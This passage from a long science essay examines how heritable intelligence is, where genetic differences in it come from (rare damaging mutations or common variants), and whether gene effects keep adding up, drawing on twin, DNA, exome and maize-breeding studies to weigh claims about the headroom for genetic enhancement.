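These were different children taking different tests at each age, which could have affected the comparison. Briley and Tucker-Drob (2013), in *Explaining the Increasing Heritability of Cognitive Ability Across Development*, avoided this problem by using only studies that had tested the same children at least twice. Heritability still rose, typically from about 36 per cent at age 4 to about 46 per cent at age 8. According to the review *Genetics and intelligence differences*, it might reach 80 per cent in later adulthood before falling to about 60 per cent after age 80.

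The rise in heritability with age could come from new genetic influences that appear as the brain matures, or from early ones growing stronger. Briley and Tucker-Drob found that new influences mattered most in early childhood, but that after age 8 the rise came from early influences growing stronger. DNA evidence from 6,495 British children fits this. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* found that the genetic influences on their IQ at different ages were too similar to tell apart.

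One likely cause is that children partly choose their own environments. A girl who finds reading slightly easier than her classmates will probably read more, and the practice will increase her lead. Her parents may then buy her more books, and her teachers may give her harder ones. Twin studies count all of this as a genetic effect, although it would mostly disappear in a place without books.

### Estimates from DNA

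Geneticists can also estimate heritability without twins, by comparing strangers, some of whom are very slightly more similar genetically than others. If pairs who are more similar genetically also have more similar scores, genes probably affect the scores, and the strength of that relationship gives an estimate of heritability. Deary and colleagues report that this method usually gives 20 to 30 per cent for intelligence, far below the estimates from adult twins. Geneticists call the gap "missing heritability".

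Most of those studies examined only common variants, so rarer ones might have explained the gap. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, using the whole genomes of 347,630 people in UK Biobank. They included about 40 million variants, some found in only 1 in 10,000 copies of the genome.

They estimated from DNA that scores on UK Biobank's two-minute reasoning test were 33 per cent heritable. Comparing relatives in the same database (171,446 pairs across all the traits studied) gave an estimate of 41 per cent. The difference could be due to chance. Across 34 traits, the DNA estimates averaged 88 per cent of the estimates from relatives, so very little heritability was missing by that comparison. But both figures for test scores are well below the 66 per cent that Haworth and colleagues found in young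 adult twins.

Wainschtein and colleagues also had to correct for geography. People whose families come from the same part of Britain tend to be slightly more similar genetically, and they may also have gone to similar schools. Without a correction, the method counts the effect of the schools as genetic. The geneticist Sasha Gusev notes in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* that the estimates for education and test scores started at 48 to 61 per cent and fell to about a third after corrections for ancestry and birthplace. The estimate for height hardly changed. He adds that nobody knows whether these corrections removed too little or too much.

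### Comparisons within families

A parent's genes can also affect a child who doesn't inherit them. A father with variants that make him enjoy reading might fill the house with books, which would help all his children. In studies that compare unrelated people, this benefit looks like an effect of the child's own genes, but editing the child's DNA would not reproduce it.

Comparing siblings avoids the problem. Siblings share about half of their variable DNA, but some pairs share a little more and others a little less. If the pairs who share more also have more similar scores, the likely reason is the genes they inherited, since every pair grew up together. But sharing varies so little that even estimates from very large studies are imprecise.

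Gusev cites a study of about 80,000 sibling pairs that estimated the heritability of education at 7.6 per cent, with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. That result is compatible with a true value of zero or 25 per cent. A study in Mexico City got minus 10 per cent, which shows how noisy the method is, since heritability cannot be negative. Scott Alexander mentions only one such study of IQ in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate*. It found 75 per cent, but he has little confidence in the figure.

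There is better evidence that standard genetic studies often misestimate the effects of individual variants. *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects* used data from 39,614 people with a parent or sibling whose DNA was also available. For cognitive ability, variants' direct effects on their carriers correlated at only 0.49 with the effects that standard studies estimate. For education, the correlation was 0.74.

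This is a serious problem for plans to edit embryos, because the total gain would probably be smaller than the sum of the standard estimates. It matters less for the claim that better combinations of variants exist, because a variant can have a real effect that nobody has measured correctly.

### What the gap means

Gusev thinks twin studies overestimate genetic effects. He compares three DNA-based methods, two of which use comparisons within families, and finds that each gives an average heritability of about 30 per cent across many traits. Twin studies of similar traits give 50 to 60 per cent. He attributes the difference to environmental influences that are counted as genetic in twin studies.

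He also doubts that even rarer variants will close the gap. When Wainschtein and colleagues added 760 million of them in a preliminary analysis, the average heritability estimate hardly changed. *Is missing heritability actually missing?* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that natural selection on the variants behind brain-related traits is too weak to keep enough of them rare.

But the averages cover mostly physical traits, and the largest sibling study Gusev uses for them included no cognitive ones. Defenders of the twin estimates also rightly point out that an unreliable test like UK Biobank's lowers measured heritability, because test error isn't genetic. Alexander describes a correction for this. Dividing 33 per cent by the test's retest correlation of 0.61 gives about 54 per cent, roughly what a perfectly reliable test would have shown.

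The twin estimate needs the same correction, though. Haworth and colleagues give the correlation between two sittings of a good test as about 0.90, and correcting for this raises their estimate from 66 to 73 per cent. With both figures corrected, the DNA estimate is about three-quarters of the twin estimate, instead of half. The quality of the test explains a lot of the gap for intelligence, but probably not all of it.

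Alexander thinks the dispute is unsettled. Blood measurements are also less heritable in UK Biobank than in twin studies, and a bad reasoning test can't explain that. But some of the usual criticisms of twin studies can't explain it either, since people don't choose their partners by white blood cell count. He also finds it odd that IQ could be more than 55 per cent heritable and education less than 10 per cent, since this would seem to mean that IQ hardly affects how well people do in education.

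Most of the evidence on test scores is compatible with a heritability between a third and two-thirds. The exact value within that range doesn't matter very much for Hsu's argument, because the genetic SD shrinks only with the square root of heritability. In the toy model based on Hsu's assumptions, the best type was about 33 genetic SDs above average. The last column of the table gives that distance in ordinary SDs for different heritabilities.

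| Heritability | Genetic SD, in IQ points | Best type in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7 | +11 SD |
| 33% | 8.6 | +19 SD |
| 50% | 10.6 | +24 SD |
| 66% | 12.2 | +27 SD |
| 80% | 13.4 | +30 SD |

Even at 10 per cent, the best genotype would be far beyond the +6 SD that Hsu guesses for von Neumann. This depends on his other assumptions, especially that gene effects keep adding up.

### Why heritability sets no upper limit

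Headroom depends much more on the number of variants and how common they are than on heritability. Suppose people differed in only one variant, which half of them had and which added one IQ point. If they all grew up in identical conditions and the test had no error, heritability would be 100 per cent, but the best possible person would be only half a point above average. In the toy model, by contrast, a heritability of 10 per cent was compatible with a gain of 11 SD.

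Heritability also leaves out genes that are the same in everybody, because they contribute nothing to the differences between people. Building a human brain requires many genes. Changing one that doesn't vary might improve the brain's design or ruin it, and twin studies can't show which.

High heritability within two groups doesn't mean that a difference between them is genetic. Suppose 200 pairs of identical twins are separated at birth. One twin from each pair grows up in a town with excellent schools and the other in a town with none, and everyone within a town has the same upbringing. Apart from luck and test error, the differences between people in the same town would be entirely genetic. But the average difference between the towns would be entirely environmental, because the two populations have the same genes.

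### Rising test scores

Something similar seems to have happened between generations. Deary and colleagues describe how the psychologist James Flynn discovered that test scores rose during the middle decades of the twentieth century. Psychologists now call this the Flynn effect, which includes the rises of up to 2 SD that Hsu cites. Flynn stressed that the rise did not change the heritability of scores among people born at the same time.

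A century is only about four generations, too short for natural selection to have had much effect, so the 30-point (2 SD) rise in test scores must be mostly environmental. But if heritability is 66 per cent, the differences in scores that don't come from genes have an SD of less than 9 points, and a 30-point rise is about 3.4 of those SDs. The average environment today would have to be better for test scores than all but about 1 in 3,300 environments a century ago.

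This could happen if conditions improved for nearly everyone. When all children spend several more years at school, their average score may rise a lot even if differences in schooling still explain little of the variation among them. The feedback that makes heritability rise with age could also help raise the average. If everyone reads slightly more, each child has better-read friends and parents, which encourages more reading.

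Nobody is sure what the rise means. It could be a real increase in people's ability to think, in which case the same human genes can produce very different levels of ability. Schools might have caused it by teaching people to reason about unfamiliar problems, or better food might have helped brains develop. Alternatively, people may have learned skills that help with tests but not much else, such as spotting patterns in rows of shapes or guessing when time is short.

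These explanations make different predictions. Better nutrition should raise scores before children start school, and it should help the worst-fed most. Better schooling should mainly help older children. If people have only become more used to tests, their scores should have risen much more than their ability to do difficult work. Several of these changes could have happened together, and Deary and colleagues still describe the cause as mysterious.

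The most able people are a reason to doubt that everyone became 2 SD better at thinking. If von Neumann was at +6 SD among people born around 1903 and everyone then improved by 2 SD, he would be at only +4 SD among people today. About 1 person in 31,600 is at or above that level, so a country of 300 million should have roughly 9,500 people as able as he was, which almost nobody believes. Perhaps better conditions helped the average person much more than the most able, or much of the rise was in skills specific to tests. Hsu's figure of +6 SD is also only a guess.

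In several countries, including Norway, scores have since stopped rising or started to fall. Food and schooling there may have already provided most of the gains they can. Even then, people would not necessarily be near a genetic limit, because the scores reflect only the present mix of genes in present conditions.

### Luck in development

Identical twins who grow up together still differ in cognitive ability, even after allowing for test error. In Haworth and colleagues' figures for young adults, these differences account for 8 per cent of the variance, or an SD of 4.2 points. This is near the lower end of the estimate from Hsu's figures in the first section. In 34 older studies, the average correlation between twins' scores was 0.86, which leaves 4 per cent of the variance, or an SD of 3 points, after allowing for test error.

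With an SD of 4.2 points, identical twins would typically differ by about 5 points in ability. Part of this difference comes from experiences that only one twin had, not from accidents of brain growth. Whatever the cause, the same genome can produce better and worse brains in the same home, which leaves some room for improvement without changing the genes.

Suppose von Neumann had an IQ of 190, six standard deviations above the mean, and luck of this kind accounts for 8 per cent of the variance in IQ. People with that score would, on average, owe about 7 of their 90 points above the mean to luck. If a thousand babies with his genes grew up in homes like his, they would average about 183, and the luckiest would reach about 197.

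So he may have been several points short of what his genes could produce. That gap is small compared with the gains in Hsu's calculation, and nobody knows how to close it deliberately. Researchers would first have to find out which accidents of development make a brain work better.

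## Harmful mutations or common variants: where the genetic differences come from

Genes account for perhaps a third to two-thirds of the differences in test scores, but that estimate doesn't identify the variants involved, and the first view and the fixed-design view disagree about them. If the differences come from rare, harmful mutations, the ablest people are those whose brains have the least wrong with them. If they come from common variants, the ablest people happened to inherit an unusually large number of helpful ones, and someone could inherit far more.

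### What each view predicts

Mutation-selection balance keeps harmful mutations rare. A given site in the DNA mutates in roughly one in 100 million copies per generation. If the mutation lowers fitness by 1 per cent, about one copy in a million will have it. A country of 60 million people, each with two copies of the site, would have about 120 carriers.

The simplest fixed-design view therefore predicts that the important variants are extremely rare and that the rare version nearly always lowers ability. Exceptional people would differ genetically from others only in having fewer of these mutations.

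Hsu expects about 10,000 sites where the unfavourable version has a frequency of 10 to 20 per cent, which is at least 100,000 times as common as the mutation in the example. But he agrees that the rarer version usually lowers ability, and his own data contain a hint of this. Pairs of low scorers tended to differ from each other at more sites than pairs of high scorers did. In his toy model, someone at −3 SD has about 1,100 unfavourable variants and someone at +3 SD has about 900. Two low scorers would then differ at about 1,960 sites and two high scorers at about 1,640, because low scorers each carry more unfavourable variants, most of which the other person lacks. This is weak evidence, though, because the same pattern could appear if the low scorers had more varied ancestry.

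### Common variants

In a genome-wide association study, researchers test hundreds of thousands of sites in the genome or more, one at a time, to see whether people with one version score higher than people with the other. Deary and colleagues report that the first such study of intelligence with more than 3,000 people, in 2011, found no reliable variants, and that studies over the next six years found few. Then in 2018, three studies of overlapping samples, each with roughly 250,000 to 300,000 people, found 187, 148 and 205 regions of the genome linked to test scores.

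A typical variant found this way explains about 0.02 per cent of the variance, according to *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence* (Hill, Arslan and colleagues, 2018). If both versions of the variant are equally common, that is about 0.3 IQ points per copy. It would take 1,000 to 1,500 such variants to account for the 20 to 30 per cent of variance that DNA studies usually attribute to common variants. The true number must be larger, since researchers find the strongest variants first.

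Polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of individual variants, predict much less than that. In the three 2018 studies they explained 4 to 7 per cent of the variance in new samples, and in another study they explained 10.6 per cent. This is partly because researchers can estimate the total effect of common variants without knowing each variant's effect exactly, while an accurate score requires a good estimate for every variant.

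Some of the apparent effect of common variants also comes from the homes that parents provide. Deary and colleagues cite a study in which a polygenic score for education explained about twice as much variance among people who grew up with their biological parents as among adoptees. This may affect intelligence less than education, but the 20 to 30 per cent probably overstates the direct effect of common variants on their carriers' brains.

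### Rare damaging mutations

To find very rare mutations, researchers have to read the DNA itself, because the chips used in most association studies test only a fixed list of known variants. Several teams have read the exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, and they usually compare three kinds of mutation. A truncating mutation cuts a protein short and often disables it. A missense mutation changes one of the protein's building blocks, which may or may not affect how the protein works. A synonymous mutation leaves the protein unchanged, so it serves as a control. If synonymous mutations were also associated with lower scores, something other than damage to proteins would probably be responsible.

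*What can rare variant genetics tell us about cognition and intellectual difficulties?* summarises an early study by Andrea Ganna and colleagues of 14,133 people in Sweden, Estonia and Finland. The team looked at genes that rarely contain serious mutations, presumably because selection removes such mutations. About a quarter of the participants had a disruptive mutation in one of these genes, and each disruptive or damaging mutation was associated with about three months less education. The effect was more than twice as large in genes especially active in the brain. Over a third of the sample had schizophrenia, but the association also appeared when the team analysed these people separately.

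Much larger samples have since confirmed the link. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, used the exomes of 454,787 people in UK Biobank and counted only variants with a frequency below 1 in 100,000, or at most about nine copies in the whole sample. People with more truncating or damaging missense mutations had less education, slower reactions and lower reasoning scores. Synonymous mutations had no clear effect on reactions or reasoning, but they were associated with very slightly more education, which suggests that a small bias remained.

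Chen and colleagues also found eight genes in which truncating mutations had large effects, all of them harmful. About 1 person in 1,900 had such a mutation in KDM5B. Carriers scored about 8 IQ points lower in reasoning and had about a year and a half less schooling. The typical common variant linked to education makes a difference of 1.4 weeks of schooling per copy, so one broken copy of KDM5B has about the same effect on schooling as 55 copies of common variants. For another gene, RC3H2, the estimated loss was 17 IQ points, but only 16 carriers had taken the reasoning test, and the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 24.

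The effects of KDM5B seem to depend on how many working copies a person has. People with two broken copies can have an intellectual disability. On memory tests, mice with one broken copy did worse than normal mice, and mice with two did worse still. A few people in the ordinary range therefore score lower because they have one broken copy of a gene that can cause disability when both copies are broken.

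Harmful mutations affect more than the brain. *Rare genetic variants in genes and loci* describes UK Biobank participants with damaging variants in 599 genes linked to developmental disorders. Besides scoring lower on cognitive tests, they tended to be shorter and heavier. The men also had fewer children, as we would expect if selection is still removing these variants.

### Why these mutations explain so little

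A mutation can lower a carrier's score by 8 points and still explain almost none of the variance, because hardly anyone has it. In Chen and colleagues' data, truncating mutations in the sensitive genes explained 0.15 per cent of the variance in education, and damaging missense mutations explained another 0.05 per cent. A polygenic score based on common variants explained 1.3 per cent, though it captured only a small part of their total effect.

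*Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) used a better measure of ability, the general factor from four tests. The main analysis covered 75,188 UK Biobank participants of European ancestry without schizophrenia, autism or intellectual disability. Each rare truncating mutation in a sensitive gene lowered the general factor by 0.071 SD, or about 1.1 IQ points, and each damaging missense mutation lowered it by 0.6 IQ points. Synonymous mutations again had no effect, and the study found none for slightly less rare mutations, those with 6 to 50 copies in the sample.

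Only 15.8 per cent of these people had a truncating mutation of this kind, and 20.5 per cent had a damaging missense mutation. By these figures, the two kinds together explain about 0.12 per cent of the variance in ability. Removing all of them would raise the average by about a third of an IQ point.

If these truncating mutations have the same effect at every level of ability, we estimate that about 12 per cent of people at +4 SD have one, compared with 16 per cent of everybody else. Very able people therefore probably have fewer of them, but lacking them can't be what makes someone exceptional, because 84 per cent of ordinary people have none either.

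The estimates are probably too low, because people with serious mutations are less likely to volunteer for a health study and finish its tests. But even if the true effects were twice as large, the mutations would explain only about half a per cent of the variance.

The more serious limitation is that these studies count only mutations that are easy to recognise as damaging. Most of the genome doesn't code for proteins, and a mutation there might slightly change how much of a protein a cell makes. Each person could have hundreds of mildly harmful mutations like that, and an exome study would miss them.

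Inherited mutations may also be milder than new ones. *Family-based analysis of the contribution of rare and common genetic variants* compared the two in people with schizophrenia. New damaging mutations roughly doubled the odds of poor school performance, although this was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Inherited damaging mutations made no detectable difference. Selection would produce this pattern, because people with the most harmful mutations are less likely to have children.

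### Estimates that include unseen variants

Hill and colleagues tried to measure the total effect of the variants that ordinary studies miss, without identifying them. They used data from about 20,000 Scottish adults, most of whom had relatives in the sample. Close relatives share long stretches of DNA, including any rare variants in them, whereas unrelated people who share a common variant usually don't share the rare variants near it.

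Common variants accounted for 23 per cent of the variance in general intelligence. Relatives were more alike than these variants could explain, and the extra similarity accounted for another 31 per cent, give or take about 6. The total of 54 per cent is close to the usual estimate from family studies.

The 31 per cent includes every inherited difference that the chip did not detect, such as missing or repeated stretches of DNA, whether or not it does harm, so it can't be read as the share due to harmful mutations. Some of it may not be genetic. Hill and colleagues allowed for similarities between siblings, couples and members of the same household, but they point out that cousins may also have gone to the same school.

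As a check, the team studied 7,019 people who were not closely related and grouped their genetic variants by frequency. Variants with a frequency between 0.1 and 1 per cent accounted for 23 per cent of the variance in intelligence, and more common ones for 28 per cent. If selection had not acted on any of these variants, the rarer group should have contributed only about 2 per cent of the genetic differences, but it contributed nearly half. This suggests that selection has kept many variants that affect intelligence from becoming common. But the 23 per cent figure is very uncertain and could be anywhere from about 4 to 41 per cent. The team also inferred many of the rarer variants from neighbouring DNA instead of reading them directly.

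Wainschtein and colleagues' heritability estimate of 33 per cent, which included rare variants, suggests that these variants play a smaller role. If common variants alone explain 20 to 30 per cent of the variation, rarer ones account for between about a tenth and two-fifths of the heritability. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different samples and tests.

### Children of related parents

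Many harmful mutations do little damage to someone who also has a working copy of the gene. If two first cousins have a child, about one-sixteenth of the child's DNA will be identical in the copies from each parent, so the child can inherit two copies of a harmful mutation from one of the cousins' shared grandparents. If such mutations lower intelligence, people with more closely related parents should score lower on intelligence tests on average.

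In *Directional dominance on stature and cognition in diverse human populations*, Joshi, Esko and colleagues (2015) estimated how closely related people's parents were, using DNA from 354,224 people in 102 samples. They looked for long stretches of DNA where both copies were the same. People with more of these stretches were shorter, scored lower on cognitive tests and had less education. The child of first cousins would have about ten months less education than the child of unrelated parents.

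Parents' education could also explain the link with relatedness. More educated people tend to move further from home, where they are less likely to meet a distant relative. Their children would then have fewer identical stretches of DNA and would also grow up in more educated homes. Joshi and colleagues found effects of similar size in populations on different continents, which makes this explanation less likely, since marriage customs vary. Comparing siblings would be a better test, because they share parents but one can inherit more identical stretches than another.

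The result supports the idea that hidden harmful variants affect ability, but it doesn't show that they cause much of the ordinary variation. In most Western countries, very few people have parents who are first cousins. The variants also need not be rare, because a fairly common variant can also do harm when a person has two copies.

### The low end of the range

One serious mutation can cause a severe intellectual disability, and comparing siblings can show how often this happens. Full siblings' IQ scores correlate at about 0.47. If low ability had the same causes at every level, the siblings of people with an IQ of 65 should average about 84, and the siblings of those with an IQ of 30 about 67.

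The first prediction is about right, but the second is badly wrong. *Thinking positively* (Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2015) reports that siblings of people with mild intellectual disability have an average IQ of about 85, while siblings of people with severe disability average close to 100. New mutations or birth injuries would explain the higher average, since they usually affect only one child in a family. Reichenberg, Cederlöf and colleagues (2016) found a similar break in Swedish records, where about the lowest half per cent of scores had different causes from the rest.

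Plomin (2022), in *The origins of intellectual disability*, makes the same distinction after reviewing a study of 37,787 people with intellectual disability. He regards the 90 per cent with mild or moderate disability as the low end of the normal range, and the rest as a separate group affected partly by new mutations and chromosome abnormalities.

Rare mutations and common variants both contribute to mild and severe intellectual disability. *Clinical and genetic characterization of intellectual disability* reports a single-gene cause in 13 per cent of patients with mild disability and 21 per cent of those with more severe disability. Among 1,096 patients in northern Finland, *Evidence for the additivity of rare and common variant burden* found more rare damaging variants in severe cases, but an equally heavy load of common variants linked to lower ability in mild and severe cases. Common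 variants can therefore increase or reduce the harm from a serious mutation. *Genetic modifiers of rare variants in monogenic developmental disorder loci* (Kingdom, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024) found that a higher polygenic score for education partly offset the effects of damaging variants in UK Biobank.

### The high end of the range

If a rare mutation made the ablest people exceptional, high ability might run in families differently from ordinary ability. Shakeshaft and colleagues looked for such a difference in the conscription test scores of 3 million 18-year-old Swedish men, including 360,000 pairs of brothers and 9,000 pairs of twins. High intelligence was about as heritable as intelligence in the rest of the range, and ran in families about as strongly. *Genetics and intelligence differences* also gives a heritability of 50 per cent within the top 15 per cent of scores, compared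 with 55 per cent overall.

But high intelligence here meant roughly the top 4 per cent of men, those with an IQ above about 126, and a few mutations with dramatic effects could go unnoticed in a group that large. The result makes it likely that able people are part of the ordinary range, but we can learn little from it about someone like von Neumann.

Spain, Pedroso and colleagues (2015) studied a much more exceptional group in *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation*. They compared 1,409 Americans who had done extremely well on college entrance tests at about age 12 with 3,253 people from the general population. They estimated the high scorers' average IQ at 176, but also placed them in the top 0.03 per cent, which begins at an IQ of about 151. A later study of almost the same people, *Fine mapping genetic associations between the HLA region and extremely high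 intelligence*, describes their IQs as above 147.

Spain and colleagues found no variant that reliably distinguished the very high scorers. They had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a variant that explained 0.15 per cent of the variance, but the typical common variant explains about 0.02 per cent. They would therefore have missed nearly all the variants that larger studies have since found.

The study tested rare variants by looking at each gene as a whole. It would probably have detected a gene in which about a dozen of the high scorers, and none of the comparison group, had rare variants. But its chip tested only a fixed list of variants, so it could not detect a mutation that was new or confined to one family. The study is therefore good evidence against a shared "genius gene", but it provides almost no evidence about mutations unique to one person.

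Spain and colleagues also tested whether rare variants tend to raise or lower ability. Among 467 rare variants that showed at least weak signs of a link, those more common in high scorers outnumbered the others by 3.4 to 1. Chance alone would have produced a ratio of 6.4 to 1, so fewer rare variants seemed to raise ability than chance would predict. The ratio expected by chance is that high because the high scorers were the smaller group. If four people have a variant, the chance that all four are high scorers is under 1 per cent, but a variant found only in the larger group would need 13 carriers to be as surprising. The shortage of variants that seemed to raise ability fits both views, although the researchers could not rule out a difference in ancestry between the groups.

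They saw no such pattern among more common variants, including those with frequencies of 5 to 15 per cent, where Hsu expects the less common version to be harmful. Only 31 variants were in that range, so this is very weak evidence against his view.

*A genome-wide association study for extremely high intelligence* (Zabaneh, Krapohl and colleagues, 2018) compared 1,238 high scorers from the same talent programme with 8,172 other people. The genetic correlation between being in the high-scoring group and ordinary differences in IQ was 0.86, so the common variants that help someone reach the top few hundredths of a per cent are mostly the same ones that separate an IQ of 95 from an IQ of 105. Again, the sample was too small to identify many individual variants, and a correlation based on common variants can't detect the effects of rare ones.

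### What common variants mean for the fixed-design view

Very rare mutations that obviously damage a protein are not the main reason people differ in intelligence, so one version of the fixed-design view now looks wrong. But common variants don't refute the whole view, because a variant can be common for several reasons.

**A common variant may be mildly harmful.** Chance can make a harmful variant common if selection against it is weak enough. For much of their history, our ancestors were genetically equivalent to a population of about 10,000 people. In a population that small, chance outweighs selection against a variant that lowers fitness by much less than 1 part in 20,000. Chen and colleagues found that rare truncating mutations in genes near the common variants for education also lower test scores, and that both kinds of variant tend to affect connections between neurons and the growth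 of new ones. The common variants might slightly weaken the same genes that the rare mutations disable.

A variant that affects performance on modern tests may have been neutral in the past, with no effect on how many children our ancestors raised. This would explain why selection did not remove either version from the population.

**Higher intelligence may involve a trade-off.** Deary and colleagues report that variants linked to higher intelligence usually go with better health and longer life, as we would expect if the versions linked to lower intelligence were mildly harmful. But the variants linked to higher intelligence also go with a slightly higher risk of autism and anorexia. Variants linked to more education, though not those linked to higher intelligence, go with a higher risk of schizophrenia.

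In the earlier example, a variant that shifted IQ by 0.3 points changed fitness by 0.1 per cent, about 20 times the level below which chance outweighs selection. Selection should eventually have made the worse version rare. If many such versions are common, intelligence probably mattered less for reproduction than the example assumes, or they had some other advantage that made up for the lower intelligence.

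It seems fair for a supporter of the fixed-design view to say that people with different common variants still have the same kind of brain, with slightly different settings. But that doesn't mean most people's brains are damaged copies of von Neumann's. When a gene is damaged, the undamaged version is nearly always the one most people have, whereas the better version of a common variant may be the less common one, and it may have drawbacks.

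### How much of the variance each can claim

The table gives rough shares of all the differences in test scores. The last column gives the spread in scores that each kind of variant would produce if nothing else differed between people.

| Kind of variant | Share of variance | SD it would produce alone |
|---|---|---|
| Common variants | 20–30% | 7–8 IQ points |
| All rarer inherited variants | 3–31% | 3–8 IQ points |
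| Rare mutations known to damage sensitive genes | 0.1–0.2% | about 0.5 IQ points |

The last row is part of the second row. The range for rarer variants is wide because the lower figure comes from the comparison with Wainschtein and colleagues' estimate, while the upper figure is Hill and colleagues' estimate based on relatives. Nobody knows what fraction of these variants is harmful.

Common variants are the better-supported explanation for the genetic differences, and they also leave more room above the ablest people. Suppose that 1,250 variants explain 25 per cent of the variance, that both versions of each are equally common, and that each copy of the better version adds 0.3 points. The average person's 2,500 copies include 1,250 of the worse version, so replacing all of these would add 375 points, or 25 SD. Harmful mutations would leave less room in a comparable case. If they explain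 10 per cent of the variance and the average person has 100 of them with equal effects, removing them all would add 47 points, or about 3 SD. Both calculations assume that the effects keep adding up.

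## Whether gene effects keep adding up beyond the observed range

Replacing every unfavourable version of 1,250 common variants would add 375 IQ points, but only if each change kept adding the same amount. Nobody has ever had more than a small part of that advantage, so studies of living people can't test the assumption directly. Breeders have pushed oil content in maize and body weight in chickens far beyond their original ranges, which is a better test of the principle, although both traits are very different from intelligence.

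### Why interactions are hard to see

In most studies of people, the effects of gene variants seem simply to add up. In *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, the animal geneticist William Hill (2010) reports that none of the 44 height variants known at the time departed from this pattern. (A different Hill led the Scottish study of intelligence in the previous section.) But he warns that variants can interact strongly and still look additive.

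Suppose that 10 per cent of people have variant A and 10 per cent have variant B. Either one alone adds a point of ability, but people with both still gain only one point. Only one person in 100 has both, so about 95 per cent of the variance they cause is additive, and a geneticist could easily miss the interaction.

Interactions are also hard to detect directly. If each of two variants occurs in 1 per cent of people, about one person in 10,000 has both. A study of 300,000 people would include about 30 such people, and the standard error of their average IQ would be nearly 3 points, about ten times the effect of a typical variant. With 10,000 variants, researchers would also have nearly 50 million pairs to test.

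Editing an embryo could combine hundreds of variants that have never occurred together in one person. Gene interactions that have little effect in today's population could then have a large effect.

### Overshooting the best setting

A brain probably has many settings that can be too high or too low, such as how easily its neurons fire. Suppose 100 variants each raise the same setting by one unit, and 10 per cent of people have each variant. The best number to have is 25, and a person loses points of ability equal to the square of their distance from 25, divided by 10.

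The average person has 10 of the variants and loses 22.5 points. The table compares the actual effect of having more of them with a forecast that assumes every variant has as large an effect as the first few.

| Number of variants | Forecast change in ability | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (average) | 0 | 0 |
| 13 (+1 SD) | +9 | +8 |
| 16 (+2 SD) | +18 | +14 |
| 25 (best) | +45 | +22.5 |
| 40 | +90 | 0 |
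| 100 | +270 | −540 |

Within the ordinary range, a straight line predicts ability fairly well, accounting for about 98 per cent of the variance. Only about one person in 77,000 has 25 or more of the variants, so even a large study would include hardly anyone with more than the best number. But someone with all 100 would be far worse off than the average person.

But overshooting does not rule out large gains. Someone who stopped at 25 would still gain 22.5 points, or about 2.5 SD. If ability depended equally on 16 separate settings like this one, getting them all right would put a person about 10 SD above average, and with 100 settings, about 25 SD. The room for improvement would depend on the number of settings, not the number of variants.

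Data from ordinary people show that more of these variants would be better, but they contain very little information about how many would be best.

Repairing harmful mutations is less likely to cause this problem, because fixing a broken gene can't overshoot unless the body had adjusted to the fault.

### A century of breeding maize

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins began an experiment at the University of Illinois with a maize variety called Burr's White. He bred some plants for more oil in their kernels and others for less, and did the same for protein. Dudley (2007) reviews the results in *From Means to QTL*. For most of the experiment, the breeders analysed individual ears and planted seed from about the best fifth. By 2005 they had completed 106 generations of selection for high oil.

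After 61 generations, the high-oil and low-oil lines were 34 standard deviations (SDs) of the original population apart, and the two protein lines were 19 apart. Each gap combines a rise in one line with a fall in the other, but most of the movement in oil was upward. The high-oil line rose from 4.7 per cent oil to 22.4 per cent after 100 generations, or roughly 43 original SDs.

The low-oil line could not have moved that far, because 4.7 per cent is only about 11 SDs above zero. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, the line levelled off at almost no oil.

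The oiliest ears in 1896 were far from the limit for maize. Gains slowed only a little, from about 0.22 percentage points of oil per generation in the first nine generations to 0.16 in generations 59 to 100. When the breeders took some of the high-oil plants after 48 generations and selected for less oil, the oil content fell, so the line still contained useful genetic variation.

Researchers have also crossed the high-oil and low-oil lines to look for the genes responsible. Hill reports that about 50 regions of DNA contributed to a difference of 17 percentage points, none of them by more than about 0.3 points. Their effects were essentially additive.

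Dudley thinks interactions also played a part, meaning that the effects of some variants depend on which others a plant has. This conclusion rests on two results taken together. If effects simply add up, crossing two lines should produce plants with an oil content halfway between theirs. Several crosses between high-oil and low-oil lines had less oil than that, while some crosses between the high-oil line and plants bred back from it had more. The first result could arise if each variant changes the oil content by a percentage of what is already there, because a cross between lines with 16 per cent and 1 per cent oil would then have about 4 per cent, not 8.5. But this can't explain why the other crosses had more oil than the halfway point.

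Interactions between genes don't necessarily reduce the gains from selection. A variant that does nothing in the original plants may become useful after other genes have changed, which gives breeders something new to select. Dudley cites a study of meat chickens in which a variant had a large effect in birds with one set of other variants and none in birds with another.

The environment can also limit the effect of gene variants. From generation 53 the breeders gave the plants nitrogen fertiliser, and the gain in the high-protein line rose from 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points per generation. Variants for higher protein presumably needed the extra nitrogen to have their full effect. Similarly, a person with very favourable variants might need unusually good teaching to benefit from them.

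It is also unclear how much of the progress came from new mutations during the experiment. Some geneticists think the results can't be explained without them. If so, part of the gain came from a century of new mutations and doesn't show how far the variants present at the start could go.

### Why oil is a poor guide to intelligence

A plant can put more oil in its kernels by putting in less of something else. Between generations 65 and 100, oil in the high-oil line rose from 16.1 to 22.4 per cent while starch fell from 43.5 to 33.6 per cent. A kernel with less starch can still grow into a plant. Intelligence, however, depends on many parts of the brain working together, so a change that helps one part could easily disrupt another.

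Natural selection may also have left more room to increase oil content in maize than intelligence in humans. Hill notes that traits closely tied to survival and reproduction generally respond faster to downward selection than to upward selection, as we would expect if natural selection had already raised them most of the way. In maize, oil content kept responding to upward selection for longer than to downward selection. If intelligence was important to our ancestors' survival, it could be harder to raise than the oil content of maize.

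Breeders also discover problems as they go, because a plant that is sterile or has little oil contributes nothing to the next generation. Someone who changed 1,000 variants in an embryo at once would have no intermediate generations in which to discover such problems.

### Chickens and guppies

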